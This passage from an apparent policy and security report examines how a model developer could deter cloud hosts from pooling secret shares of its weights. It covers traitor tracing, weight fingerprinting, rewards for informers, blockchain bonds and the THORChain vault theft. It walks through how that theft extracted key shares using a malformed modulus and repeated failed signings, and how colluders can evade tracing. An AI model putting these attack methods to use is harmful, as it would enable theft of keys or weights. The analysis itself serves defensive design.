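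A group smaller than t can also sell a decoder, but the buyer then has to supply partial decryptions from other hosts. Boneh and colleagues distinguished two kinds. A universal decoder works whenever the builders' keys and the buyer's partial decryptions come from at least t hosts in total, and the tracer can identify at least one of its builders. An exact decoder works only if the buyer supplies exactly the missing number of partial decryptions, all from hosts outside the group. In a large network, a tracer that doesn't know the group will almost never find an input that works for an exact decoder. With 300 hosts, a threshold of 100 and 50 colluders, only about 1 in 23,000 random choices of 50 hosts avoids all the colluders. The researchers proved that tracing is impossible in such cases, though a tracer that already suspects a particular group can confirm its guilt.

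This impossibility hardly matters when the hosts are a few cloud companies. In a 3-of-5 split with two colluders, a tracer that has all the keys can give an exact decoder each host's partial decryption in turn. The decoder will fail with those from the two hosts that built it and work with those from the other three.

An online decryption service is a more serious problem. The colluders keep the decoder and decrypt messages that the buyer sends them. They can remember earlier queries and shut the service down when they see the kind of malformed message that tracers use. Boneh and colleagues thought that buyers might reject this arrangement, because the colluders would see each decrypted message first and could exploit it. That drawback would do little to protect a model developer, because customers of a service that runs stolen weights only want the model's answers and lose nothing if the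 hosts have the model too.

Several papers have since made these schemes more practical. *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) shrank keys and messages so that their size barely grows with the number of hosts. In earlier schemes, the size either grew at least with the cube root of that number or was kept down using indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful but impractical tool. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) removed the secret tracing key, so anyone can run the test. This would suit slashing, because hosts would not have to trust the developer's account of the result.

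Most schemes identify only one colluder, even though at least t must have taken part. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) proved in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* that, with existing techniques, identifying nearly t colluders requires messages whose size grows at least in proportion to t. Their scheme identifies t colluders with messages whose size grows with t². Messages that large are a heavy burden for a blockchain with hundreds of members, but probably not for three hosts. Punishing all three hosts instead of one could cut the necessary bond by two thirds.

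However, Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026) showed that existing tracing techniques are vulnerable when the buyer is also one of the key holders. Bormet and Othman (2026) pointed out in *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Partial-Insider Resilience* that colluders can use the partial decryptions that honest hosts publish in normal operation to evade tracing or to frame those hosts.

### What carries over to weights

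Colluders who sell a decoder for future transactions have to include key material in it, because the transactions don't exist yet. Model weights already exist and work without a key. If the developer encrypted them and split the key among the hosts, t hosts could decrypt the file once and pass on the weights without any trace of the key. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan described the same limit in pay television, where nobody can trace a subscriber who decrypts a program and streams it anonymously.

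The hosts also have to compute on their shares, which makes traceable shares harder to use. Hosts can't directly add the traceable shares that Goyal, Song and Srinivasan designed, as they can with ordinary ones. Even if the original shares were traceable, the hosts could sell the untraceable shares of intermediate results that they produce during the computation.

The three researchers therefore built a separate protocol, in which the client prepares a scrambled table for every logic gate in the computation and gives the hosts traceable shares of each entry. The scrambling is safe for only one use, so the client would have to prepare new tables for every prompt. A large model does billions of multiplications per token, and each takes many gates, so this is far from practical.

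Shares with secret positions are easier to add than to multiply. During a multiplication, the hosts would normally need to know each other's positions to combine the values they reveal, and the positions would then no longer work as secret evidence. Baghery and colleagues kept the positions public and put the incriminating part of the share elsewhere, partly to make their scheme more useful in larger protocols. This choice doesn't change what happens when t hosts rebuild the weights.

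### Marks in the weights

A developer can also fingerprint the model, for example by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt or by changing many weights slightly in a secret pattern. The developer can test for the answer through a public chat service, but usually needs a copy of the weights to check for the pattern. Thieves can try to remove either fingerprint by training the model further, compressing it or merging it with another. They can also train a new model on the stolen model's answers, and the new model may not contain the weight pattern.

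If the fingerprint survives, it helps prove that a suspect model is a stolen copy. It doesn't identify the hosts that leaked it, since every pair in a 2-of-3 split rebuilds the same weights with the same fingerprint. To identify them, the developer has to give different hosts differently marked copies.

Suppose hosts A, B and C hold one copy in a 2-of-3 split, and hosts D, E and F hold another copy with a different mark. A stolen model turns up with the second mark. If the mark is genuine and the developer did not leak the copy itself, the shares came from D, E or F, not from A, B or C. But any two of D, E and F could have rebuilt the model, or all three could have done it together. The developer may punish an honest host if it confiscates all three bonds, but if it requires proof against a particular host, it can't punish anyone based on the mark alone.

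The ambiguity disappears if rebuilding a copy requires shares from every host in its group. With three hosts, the developer could make three marked copies and split one between A and B, one between A and C, and one between B and C. Each host would hold two shares, and the model could still run if one host went offline. A leaked copy with the B–C mark would implicate both B and C. They could not easily frame A, because rebuilding either of the other copies requires a share that only A holds.

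| Arrangement | Marked copies | What an intact mark reveals |
|---|---|---|
| One 2-of-3 group | 1 | The model is stolen |
| Two 2-of-3 groups | 2 | At least two of three particular hosts' shares leaked |
| A separate copy for each pair of three hosts | 3 | Both hosts whose shares leaked |

The number of copies rises quickly in larger groups. To get the same result as a 3-of-5 split, the developer would need ten copies, one for every set of three hosts, and each host would hold shares of six of them. The developer would also have to check that the marks don't make the model worse.

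Colluders with more than one copy can compare them and average out the differences. If a weight is 42.01 in one copy and 41.99 in another, averaging gives 42 and removes the mark. Fingerprinting codes, which also determine the left and right keys in threshold traitor tracing, can link a mixture of marked copies to at least one of its sources. But Goyal, Song and Srinivasan noted that these codes assume limits on how colluders can combine the copies. People who have the full weights can average or retrain all of them, so the guarantee may not hold.

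Marks also bring back the problem of the untrustworthy dealer. A developer that makes the marked copies, or a dishonest employee there, could leak one and blame the hosts. The developer could ask an independent party to mark and split the weights and then destroy the marked originals, although the hosts would have to trust that party. The developer should also lodge a sealed description of each mark before handing out the shares, so that it can't invent a match later. Proving the match in court may reveal how to remove the mark from other copies.

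Even an undisputed mark shows only which hosts' shares someone combined. It can't show whether a host's management agreed to the leak, a technician took a bribe or an intruder copied the share. To find that out, the developer would need access logs, payment records or testimony from someone who took part.

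## Can colluding hosts be led to inform on each other?

Hosts that secretly pool their shares may leave no evidence that an outsider can find, but each host knows what the others did. A developer can try to exploit this by paying the first host that reports the pooling and confiscating the others' bonds. Deterrence then depends less on the developer's ability to trace a leak than on how much the hosts trust each other, whether an informer can prove the pooling happened, and whether the colluders can punish informers.

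### When informing pays

Suppose two hosts have each posted a bond B. They pool their shares for a total gain G and split it equally. The first to inform keeps its bond and receives a reward R, and the other loses its bond. If both rush to inform, each has an even chance of being first. Assume for now that the stolen copies keep their value whatever happens and that outsiders can never trace the leak. Host 1 then ends up with:

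| | Host 2 stays silent | Host 2 informs |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 stays silent | G/2 | G/2 − B |
| Host 1 informs | G/2 + R | G/2 + (R − B)/2 |

Host 1 does better by informing in both columns, and host 2's payoffs are symmetric, so both inform and each can expect G/2 + (R − B)/2. Hosts that foresee this won't pool their shares if that amount is negative, which happens when B > G + R. With a gain of $1 billion, a reward of $600 million and bonds of $3 billion, the two hosts would make $500 million each if both stayed silent, but would lose an average of $700 million each if both raced to inform.

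If the informer received the entire bond another host loses, the hosts would only be passing money between themselves, and they would still have the weights. Part of the bond therefore has to go to the developer or be destroyed, so a larger reward for informing requires a larger bond.

The reward matters more if exposure wipes out the gain, for example because a court stops both hosts from using the model. Host 1 then gives up G/2 by informing on a silent partner, so R must exceed $500 million in the example. Even weak tracing lowers the reward needed. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of exposing the hosts anyway, silence is worth 0.9 × $500 million − 0.1 × $3 billion, or $150 million, and any reward above that is enough. But hosts that plan to steal later models together also give up those gains by informing, so the reward has to cover them too.

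*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) proposes an escrow for groups that hold a key in shares. Each member pays a deposit into a smart contract. If someone reports collusion, the contract rewards the informer and slashes everyone else's deposit.

Penalizing every host except the one that reports can punish innocent hosts. Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, studied a similar rule, in which the first party to prove that it knows something about the secret wins and all the others pay. In a 2-of-3 split, hosts 1 and 2 could collude, host 1 could report, and host 3 would lose its bond along with host 2. The researchers propose restricting which groups can rebuild the secret. With four hosts, for instance, the developer could allow only hosts 1 and 2, or hosts 3 and 4, to rebuild it. A report from host 1 would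 then implicate only host 2. However, the model would stop if one host from each pair went offline, whereas a 2-of-4 split would keep working after losing any two hosts.

Knowing the secret is also poor proof of collusion when the secret is a set of weights, because the developer knows them too. The developer could give host 1 a copy, have host 1 accuse host 2, and share the reward with host 1.

### What an informer can prove

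An informer could instead present another host's share. *F3B* (Zhang, Merino and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for another blockchain committee, whose members hold shares of the keys to pending transactions. Each member posts a stake, and anyone who presents a member's valid share too early can claim that member's stake. This deters members from handing out shares that others can verify, but colluders may not need to hand out such shares.

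*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) considers having the developer sign every share, so that a host holding another host's signed share would have proof of who sent it. But the sender can remove the signature, and the share still works. Signing also doesn't stop the developer from framing a host.

Colluders can even avoid showing each other their shares, which leaves none of them with evidence to show a judge. Just as hosts can run a model on shares, they can feed their shares into a joint computation that rebuilds the secret and reveals only the part they want.

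Dziembowski and colleagues wanted a scheme with two properties. Punishability means that if t or more hosts learn anything about the secret without permission, at least one of them obtains a proof that a judge, such as a smart contract, will accept. Unframability means that the developer and all the other hosts together can't produce a proof against a host that followed the rules.

Their method uses a hash function, a kind of one-way function that can be reversed only by guessing inputs. One computer can calculate millions of hashes per second. Calculating a hash jointly, with the input split between machines that don't trust each other, is far slower. For two hosts, the scheme works like this:

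1. Each host picks a long random string and keeps it private. The developer picks a short random string, Y.
2. The three of them jointly calculate a hash of Y and X, where X combines the two hosts' strings. Nobody sees X. The judge records the hash.
3. They repeat this many times. The developer encrypts the secret under a key that depends on all the Ys and gives the hosts the encrypted version.
4. To read the secret, the hosts have to combine their strings into each X and try possible Ys until the hashes match.
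5. Whoever runs this search ends up knowing an X and its Y. The judge can check them with a single hash.

With 128 repetitions and 20-bit Ys, the search takes about 67 million hashes on average. One machine can do that quickly, but that machine then has the proof. To avoid creating a proof, the colluders would have to run the search jointly, and the guarantee holds as long as they can't jointly calculate more than about 8 million hashes in the time allowed. Nobody could know X unless both hosts had contributed their strings, so the proof also shows that the other host took part. An honest host is safe because the developer never learns its string. For other thresholds, the parties run a two-host version for every pair.

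Only the host that runs the search can inform, so colluders would have the member they trust most run it. Gong and colleagues objected that colluders might use another channel, such as a cloud service that computes on encrypted data. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) have since designed a version that also works when colluders use a third party they all trust, such as a smart contract. Their version also does not require honest hosts to do the joint hashing.

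No version works if one party controls t shares, because that party has no accomplice to betray it. Dziembowski and colleagues also count hosts that would never betray each other as a single party. Two subsidiaries of one company could be one such party, and so could two hosts under the same government's orders. An intruder who copies t shares has no accomplice among the hosts either.

### Why weights in use are harder to protect

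The scheme is meant for secrets that will become public, such as sealed bids, pending transactions and embargoed documents. The hosts' deposits stay locked until then. Afterwards, a proof no longer shows collusion, because everyone knows the secret. Model weights have no release date, so the bonds would have to stay locked until the model lost its value, which is expensive but possible.

The larger problem is that hosts need to use the weights all the time. To run the model, they need ordinary shares, which they can pool without doing any search. They may not need to pool them, since they could run the agreed protocol on prompts from a customer the developer doesn't know about and sell the answers. Making joint computation on the weights infeasible would prevent this, but would also stop the model from running. Snitching could therefore protect an encrypted backup of the weights, but not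 a model in service.

### When colluders bind each other

Colluders can also counter a reward for informing with a penalty of their own. They pay deposits into their own smart contract, which confiscates the deposits if anyone informs. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) calls this smart collusion.

They proved that no reward scheme can withstand this if the colluders' deposits are large enough. Suppose three hosts have each posted a bond of $1 billion and all three collude. The scheme can't pay out more than it confiscates, so an informer receives at most $3 billion, including its own $1 billion bond, for a net gain of at most $2 billion. Each host therefore puts $2 billion into the colluders' contract before they pool their shares. The contract destroys all the deposits if anyone informs and returns them if everyone stays silent, so informing no longer pays.

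Anonymous reporting doesn't help, because the colluders' contract punishes all of them, whoever informed. Proof that identifies all the colluders doesn't help either. The developer can require larger bonds, but the colluders can then increase their own deposits.

The developer can still make collusion expensive. Let V be each colluder's gain. Kelkar and colleagues set each bond slightly above V + γ, where γ is an extra amount that the designer chooses. If exactly one report arrives, the informer gets all the bonds. If several arrive, everyone loses their bonds and nobody gets a reward. After a single report, each of the other colluders has gained V but lost its bond, a net loss of more than γ. It would join such a plan only if the informer had to compensate it. With t colluders, the compensation totals more than (t − 1)γ, and the colluders' contract can take it only from the informer's deposit.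 If the deposit is any smaller, at least one colluder would lose money and so refuses to take part.

In the researchers' example, 1,000 members each add $1,000 to the basic bond, so colluders would need deposits of about $1 million each. The advantage is much smaller with a few cloud hosts. If three hosts could gain $1 billion each, bonds of $2 billion would withstand deposits of up to $2 billion. With two hosts, each extra dollar of bond withstands only one extra dollar of deposit. The bond must also cover each colluder's gain, V, before the extra amount has this effect, so it can be small only when V is small.

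Cloud companies may find such contracts harder to use than anonymous blockchain members do. A court is unlikely to enforce a promise to conceal a theft, and a listed company would struggle to hide a $2 billion deposit from its auditors. But companies that buy from and invest in each other have other ways to retaliate against an informer. Gong (2025) pointed out in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* that hosts that fully trust each other are harder to deter than hosts bound by penalties. Existing schemes can only limit the size of a fully trusting group, and only if the secret loses value as more parties learn it. This is partly true of weights, because companies with the same model compete.

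Customers are another possible source of reports. Kelkar and colleagues showed that permanent bonds can deter servers from selling unrecorded services to short-term customers, because a customer could inform after the servers returned its deposit, and few customers would agree to leave a deposit locked up forever. However, the customer needs an output that proves where it came from, such as a digital signature, and a chatbot's answer doesn't prove which weights produced it.

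### Evidence from cartels

Competition authorities have long rewarded those who inform on price-fixing cartels. Under a policy the US Department of Justice adopted in 1993, a company that meets certain conditions automatically escapes prosecution if it is the first to confess before an investigation starts, and so do its employees who cooperate.

The economist Nathan Miller studied the effects in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he used those the department charged between 1985 and 2005. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should rise after 1993. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller found this pattern and estimated that the policy raised the detection rate by 62 percent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent.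 Both figures depend on his model of how cartels form and collapse, and he had no comparison group.

Laboratory experiments can set the chance of detection directly. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2015), pairs of participants played competing firms that could agree on prices. When the first to report escaped the fine, high fines strongly deterred cartels even with no chance of outside detection. The main reason appeared to be fear that the partner would report. This supports the payoff table's central prediction, although the stakes were tiny and the participants couldn't sign retaliation contracts.

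Members of a price-fixing cartel probably have more reasons to inform on each other than hosts who pool their shares. Price-fixers have to keep coordinating, and any of them can cheat by cutting prices, while hosts need to exchange shares only once. The Justice Department's promise of leniency covers antitrust crimes but not trade secret theft. A developer can waive its own claims against the first host to report, but it can't stop prosecutors from charging that host.

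### Employees as informers

Even if two colluding hosts trust each other, they may still depend on the silence of the staff who copied the files. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), and found that employees had exposed 17 percent of them. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where people who report false bills to the government can often claim part of the recovered money, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Of the employees whose names were known, 82 percent said that, as a result of informing, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

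A host's bond could pay for large rewards for reporting a leak. One percent of a $3 billion bond is $30 million, or 15 times what the technician in the earlier example would lose if dismissed. The developer would have to deny the reward to anyone who arranged the leak in order to report it.

US law gives such employees some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with staff, or they can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the act from an employee who wasn't told.

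The immunity doesn't clearly cover a technician who goes straight to the developer, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a system to collect evidence. It also doesn't stop the host from firing the technician. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million, but only for violations of securities law. Those might include a host misleading its investors about the theft. A developer that wants to hear from a host's technicians would therefore need to put a reward, a way to report and a ban on retaliation into the hosting contract.

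## What do networks that hold keys in shares punish?

Several blockchain networks split valuable keys into shares and take bonds from the members that hold them. These arrangements are the closest working examples of what a developer might demand from a model's hosts. The networks mainly punish members for moving coins without permission and for failing to respond. Members that secretly pool their shares usually lose nothing unless someone then uses the key in public.

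### The written rules

tBTC lets people use bitcoin on Ethereum, another blockchain. A user sends bitcoin to a wallet whose signers hold its key in shares, and receives an equivalent token on Ethereum. Under the rules that tBTC (2020) published for its first version, each wallet had three signers, who posted bonds in ether, Ethereum's currency. The signers belonged to a network called Keep, which also ran a random beacon, a service in which groups of 64 members jointly produced random numbers. Keep Network's *Staking risks* lists the penalties for both services, some of which the members paid in Keep's own token, KEEP.

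THORChain swaps coins between blockchains. Its members, called nodes, hold the keys to shared wallets called vaults and post bonds in THORChain's token, RUNE. According to THORChain's *Security*, if anyone moves coins out of a vault without authorization, the nodes in that vault lose more than the amount taken.

The other two networks in the table protect secrets as well as, or instead of, coins. Lit Protocol's nodes jointly sign and encrypt data for applications. *Cryptoeconomic Security*, a page written before the network's token launched, describes its rules. Zama's nodes share a key that can decrypt confidential data on several blockchains. Zama's *KMS* describes how they manage the key but doesn't mention bonds. The protocol's litepaper, a broader overview, says operators stake Zama's own token and can lose it through a governance decision.

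| Network | What the shares control | Members needed | Bond | Punishable acts | Evidence | Is secret pooling punishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tBTC v1 | Bitcoin | 3 of 3 | Ether worth 150% of the bitcoin, plus KEEP | Unauthorized signing; failing to serve | The signature; a missed deadline | Only if someone presents an unauthorized signature |
| Keep random beacon | Random numbers | More than half of 64 | KEEP | Fraudulent signing; most of a group being offline | The signature; about 90 minutes of silence | Only if a fraudulent signature appears |
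| THORChain | Coins on several blockchains | About two-thirds, such as 12 of 18 | RUNE | Unauthorized transfers; failed signings | The transfer; the failure | Only if coins move |
| Lit Protocol | Signing and encryption keys | A threshold of nodes | Lit's token | Being offline or unresponsive | Missed responses | No |
| Zama | A decryption key | 9 of 13 to decrypt | Zama's token | Governance decides | Governance decides | Possibly, but only if someone discovers it |

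Downtime is easy to punish because everyone can see a missed deadline. But punishing it can discourage caution, since a host that switches off its machines because it suspects an intruder would lose money. The rule also wouldn't penalize a host that pools its share and stays online. Lit Protocol uses slashing only to keep nodes available, and relies on secure hardware and the threshold to keep them honest.

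### How tBTC v1 made theft unprofitable

Suppose a user deposited 1 BTC with three tBTC signers, each with a bond worth half a bitcoin. If the three stole the deposit and split it equally, each gained a third of a bitcoin but lost its bond, its KEEP tokens and any future fees.

These bonds could be small because theft was easy to prove. To steal bitcoin, the signers had to publish a signature that the tBTC contract had not authorized. Anyone could present that signature to the contract, which confiscated all three bonds. This punished no innocent signer, because all three had to take part in every signature. Under Becker's rule, a total bond of 1.5 times the gain is enough as long as the probability of punishment is above two-thirds. If only one theft in ten led to punishment, the same deposit would have needed bonds worth 10 BTC.

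The contract sold the confiscated ether to repay the user, and whoever had presented the proof could receive what remained. This gave outsiders a good reason to look for theft. Signers had little reason to inform, because at most half a bitcoin's worth of ether remained after the user got 1 BTC back, and an informing signer would have lost the same amount from its own bond.

Signers who failed to return a deposit in time, for example because a machine broke, lost less than signers who stole it. The contract again repaid the user from the signers' bonds, but it gave them back half of the remainder, up to 0.25 BTC. They could also agree to recover the bitcoin still in the wallet. The failure therefore cost the group about 0.25 BTC, compared with 0.5 BTC plus its KEEP tokens for theft.

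The main weakness was that the bond was in ether while the signers could steal bitcoin. If ether lost a third of its value against bitcoin, a 150 percent bond shrank to 100 percent. The contract relied on a price feed, a regularly updated report of exchange rates, to detect such drops and trigger a response. tBTC described help from the feed's operator to the signers as the strongest known attack. If the feed reported twice ether's true value, a bond that appeared to cover 150 percent of the bitcoin really covered 75 percent, and signers who stole 1 BTC lost only 0.75 BTC. Model weights have no market price, so even an accurate feed could not show the developer when a host's bond had become too small.

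### Why tBTC gave up the matching bonds

Keep Network's *tBTC v2* reported that v1 had operated since September 2020 without a security incident. This is consistent with the bonds having worked, though nobody knows how many signers would have stolen without them. But Keep Network said the collateral held back growth. Version 1 could hold at most 1,000 BTC, which required signers to lock up ether worth 1,500 BTC. Keep Network wanted v2 to hold 100,000 BTC, which would have required ether worth 150,000 BTC at the same ratio.

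Version 2 dropped the matching bonds. Keep planned to protect users instead with coverage pools, in which passive investors put up money in return for a share of the fees and absorb losses. This makes it easier to raise capital because the investors don't have to run machines. But a pool compensates the victims of a theft without taking anything from the thieves, so it is closer to insurance than to a bond.

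To prevent theft, v2 relies more on having many signers. Each wallet has 100, and it takes 51 of them to move the bitcoin. Suppose that 30 percent of a large pool of signers would steal if they had the chance. A randomly chosen group of three would consist entirely of such signers about once in 37 draws. A random group of 100 would include at least 51 of them about once in 110,000 draws.

A model developer cannot easily copy this. Only a few companies have enough chips to run a frontier model, and the developer picks them by name, so it has no large pool of strangers from which to draw a group. A group of 100 hosts computing on shares would also exchange far more data than a group of three. A developer that wants bonds to deter collusion is therefore left with something like v1, whose designers found its capital costs too high.

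### How one node emptied a THORChain vault

The May 2026 theft from THORChain shows that a bond can fail to deter a node operator when it is worth less than what the operator can steal. THORChain (2026) gave the timeline in its first report on the case. On May 1, a newcomer to the developers' chat server, presumably the attacker, began asking how to get a node into the network. The node joined on May 13 with a bond of about 635,000 RUNE, and the software randomly assigned it to one of five vaults. On May 15 its operator, who by then had the vault's complete key, took about $10.7 million.

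The attacker apparently had no accomplices. A vault with 18 nodes needs 12 of them to sign, so the designers had expected any theft to involve at least two-thirds of the vault. This attacker extracted the other nodes' shares through flaws in the signing software. In a second report, THORChain (2026) explained the method:

1. To sign a transaction together, nodes do arithmetic on each other's secrets in encrypted form. Each node supplies an encryption key based on a very large number, which should be the product of two large primes.
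2. The attacker used the product of 17 small primes and one enormous one. The software checked the number's size and ruled out the smallest factors, but could not tell how many primes it contained.
3. Each time another node did arithmetic with this key, the attacker learned a small piece of that node's share.
4. The attacker then made the signing fail, so that the nodes would try again. After 864 failures in two and a half days, the attacker had enough pieces to rebuild the vault's key.

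Each piece was the remainder from dividing a share by some number. The third report, by THORChain's security team, uses the example of a share of 23, which leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. No other number below 105 leaves the same three remainders. The real shares were far longer, but about 16 remainders were enough to recover each one. The method also needed two more flaws. One let the attacker submit an invalid number with a proof that passed, and the other exposed the random value meant to hide each answer. The maintainers of the original software had fixed all three flaws by 2024, but THORChain was still running an older version because nobody had realized that the flaws could be combined.

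THORChain penalizes nodes for failed signings, but only lightly, because honest nodes often fail too. The attacker simply paid the penalties. One node accounted for far more than its share of the failures, but nobody was counting failures by node at the time.

### What the attacker lost

THORChain's *State of the Network* (2026) reports an average bond of 968,098 RUNE, or about $567,000, at the end of May. At that price, the attacker's 635,000 RUNE were worth about $372,000. THORChain confiscated all of it, but the theft had brought in about 29 times as much, so even the certainty of losing the RUNE would not have deterred the attacker.

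If one node can empty a vault, each node's bond has to match the value of the whole vault. With 93 active nodes and $10.7 million at stake, the bonds would have had to total nearly $1 billion, about 19 times the $52 million that all nodes had posted. The bonds also look too small for the kind of theft the designers had in mind. Twelve colluding nodes with average bonds would have lost about $6.8 million in total, well below the $10.7 million at stake. Even all 18 bonds in a vault of that size would have totaled only about $10.2 million, so THORChain could not have enforced its written rule of taking more than the amount stolen.

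In an opinion piece on THORChain's blog, Boone Wheeler, a contributor to the project, had described how its bonds weakened. The original design aimed for bonds worth twice the outside coins in the network. To grow, THORChain let RUNE holders contribute to the bonds of nodes run by other people, so operators were no longer risking only their own money. If operators owned half of their bonds, the 12 colluders would lose only $3.4 million of their own. Some operators also run several nodes, so fewer people have to conspire. In THORChain's defense, Wheeler noted that many operators are known by name to their funders and probably have legal agreements with them. The attacker's node, however, had no outside funders.

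A bond in the network's own token is supposed to add a further deterrent, because a theft lowers the token's value. The news site Parameter reported that RUNE fell from over $0.58 to about $0.50 on news of the theft. That cost the attacker about $50,000 on paper. The network's bonds, which total about 89 million RUNE, temporarily lost about $7 million in value, and other nodes bore more than 99 percent of that loss.

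The bond may have helped in at least one way. THORChain's working theory was that the attacker left the other vaults alone for lack of capital, since attacking each one would have required another node with its own bond. A bond can apparently limit how many attempts a poorly funded attacker makes, but cloud companies are not short of capital.

### Finding the culprit and sparing the others

The stolen key produced valid signatures, so nothing about the theft pointed to a particular node. According to THORChain's announcements to node operators, developers traced the money and found links between the Ethereum addresses that had paid for the new node's bond and the addresses that received the stolen coins. A careful thief might have avoided linking these addresses. Hosts that pool their shares of a model don't need to send each other anything on a public blockchain, so they would leave no such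 trail.

The written rule would have penalized every node in the vault, and developers discussed this in the first days, but THORChain eventually slashed only the attacker. The security firm QuillAudits reported that the vault's operators had lost bonds because of the theft, but THORChain's own report for May states that innocent nodes in the same vault would face no penalty. If THORChain had followed its rule in an 18-node vault, 17 of the 18 punished nodes would have been innocent.

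Hosts of model weights should expect the same problem. If a 2-of-3 split leaks, a marked copy might prove whose shares someone combined, as with the tracing schemes discussed earlier. But a flaw in the software that computes on shares could have exposed those shares without either host's knowledge. Hosts would probably refuse to post a bond they could lose to a bug in the developer's code. Some might also collude and then blame a bug, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

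Timing also helped, because operators voted within hours of the theft to stop nodes from joining or leaving, so the attacker could not withdraw the bond. The attacker couldn't have waited much longer to use the key, because THORChain aims to replace its vaults and their keys about every three days. A thief therefore has to use a stolen key while their bond is still locked up. But stolen weights keep working, so a host could pool its share with the others, collect its bond at the end of the contract, and start using the copy afterwards.

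### Who paid for the missing coins

The attacker's bond was worth about 3.5 percent of the loss. THORChain's *ADR 028*, the recovery plan that node operators approved, divided the remaining shortfall among other parties in a fixed order:

- The network's own deposits in the affected trading pools came first.
- Synthetic assets that belonged to its reserve came next. These are tokens that track the price of coins such as bitcoin.
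- Savers, who had deposited a single kind of coin to earn interest, absorbed what was left in their pools.
- The project's treasury gave up some of its own deposits in pools that had no savers.

Ordinary liquidity providers, who supply the coins that others trade against, lost none of their deposits. The treasury also agreed to compensate a user whose large trade was less than half finished when the network stopped. Trading did not resume for more than five weeks (The Block, *THORChain resumes trading five weeks after $10.7 million exploit*, 2026), so honest nodes also went without fees. A June software upgrade included the accounting changes, but THORChain (2026) still described the financial recovery as unfinished in its second-quarter report.

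THORChain could spread the loss because coins are interchangeable, so replacing the missing bitcoin left depositors as well off as before. A bond or a coverage pool could pay a developer whose weights had leaked, but the payment could not make the weights secret again.

Some repairs that THORChain considered would reduce what a node can steal instead of increasing its bond. New nodes might start in vaults with little money and move to richer ones over time, or wait several months before joining. *THORChain Path to Restart* (Raynalytics, 2026) summarizes a discussion in which a security engineer suggested keeping about 80 percent of the coins in vaults that rarely sign. A developer said the current method of assigning nodes was meant to stop one party from controlling two-thirds of a vault, not to stop a single node with a software exploit.

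A developer could adopt the first idea by giving a new host shares of an older model before trusting it with the latest one. The developer could not keep 80 percent of a model in storage, because running the model generally requires all its layers. It might withhold its best model from outside hosts, but it would then lose the revenue that made those hosts necessary.

### Stolen coins are visible and copied secrets are not

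The THORChain attack had two stages, and the network detected only the second. The attacker first copied other nodes' secrets for two and a half days without triggering an alarm. Minutes after the attacker moved the coins, the software detected that the vault's balance no longer matched its records, and within an hour it had automatically halted trading on six blockchains. If the attacker had wanted the key to read confidential data, there would have been no second stage to detect.

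The same holds for the other networks that guard coins. Three tBTC signers could have pooled their shares on the day they created a wallet, and the contract would not have detected it until they moved the bitcoin. Holding the complete key earned them nothing by itself, so it made sense to penalize them only after a theft. The random beacon was more exposed, because a majority of a group could presumably have worked out the next random number early and bet on it without publishing a fraudulent signature.

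Hosts profit from having the weights whether or not anyone else ever finds out, as they do with the beacon's numbers but not with bitcoin. Slashing rules written for coins would therefore cover hosts that sell a stolen model openly, if someone could trace it, but not hosts that study the model in private or use its answers to train their own.

### How Zama protects a secret

Zama's problem is the closest to a model developer's, because its nodes guard a key that is valuable for what it can decrypt. Thirteen organizations each run a node. Zama describes them as reputable, and colluding would put that reputation at risk. They could also lose their staked tokens, but only if someone discovered the collusion.

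In Zama, decryption requests go through a gateway that logs them publicly on a blockchain, and each node signs its answers. If one node returns a wrong answer, the others can see it and outvote it, which protects against sabotage. But nodes that decrypt something for themselves don't have to send a request to the gateway or sign anything, so honest operators watching the log would see only normal traffic.

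Rebuilding the key may also take fewer nodes than decrypting reliably does. Zama gives the example of needing 9 of 13 nodes to decrypt reliably, and its system tolerates dishonesty by up to a third of the nodes, or four of the 13. Schemes of this kind often hide the key on a curve that any five shares determine, and use the additional shares to correct errors. If Zama's does so, five colluding nodes could rebuild the key. Developers who split a model should likewise check how many shares reveal the weights, since that may be fewer than the number of hosts needed to run it.

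Zama also uses hardware to prevent collusion. By default, each node runs inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment on Amazon's cloud that even the node's operator can't look into. Zama says one purpose of this design is to stop operators from selling their shares, since they never see them. If the enclave works, it is better than a bond because it prevents the leak, while a bond can be taken only if someone discovers the leak. But all 13 organizations depend on the same technology, so a single flaw in it or a dishonest supplier could expose all their shares.

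Enclaves offer weaker protection when the hosts are cloud companies. Zama's operators are Amazon's customers, and the enclave shuts them out of machines that Amazon controls. If Amazon held a model share in its own enclave, it would control the enclave meant to protect the share from Amazon. The developer could require Amazon to use hardware designed by another company, but Amazon's staff would still have physical access to the machine.

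## How large a bond would frontier weights need?

By Becker's rule, the size of a bond depends on what the hosts gain from the weights. That gain is one of four amounts that are easy to confuse:

- The replacement cost is what someone would have to spend to train an equally good model.
- The leakers' gain is what the hosts earn by selling the weights or using them.
- The owner's loss is what the leak costs the developer in sales, prices and market value.
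- The harm to third parties is the damage that users of the stolen model do to everyone else.

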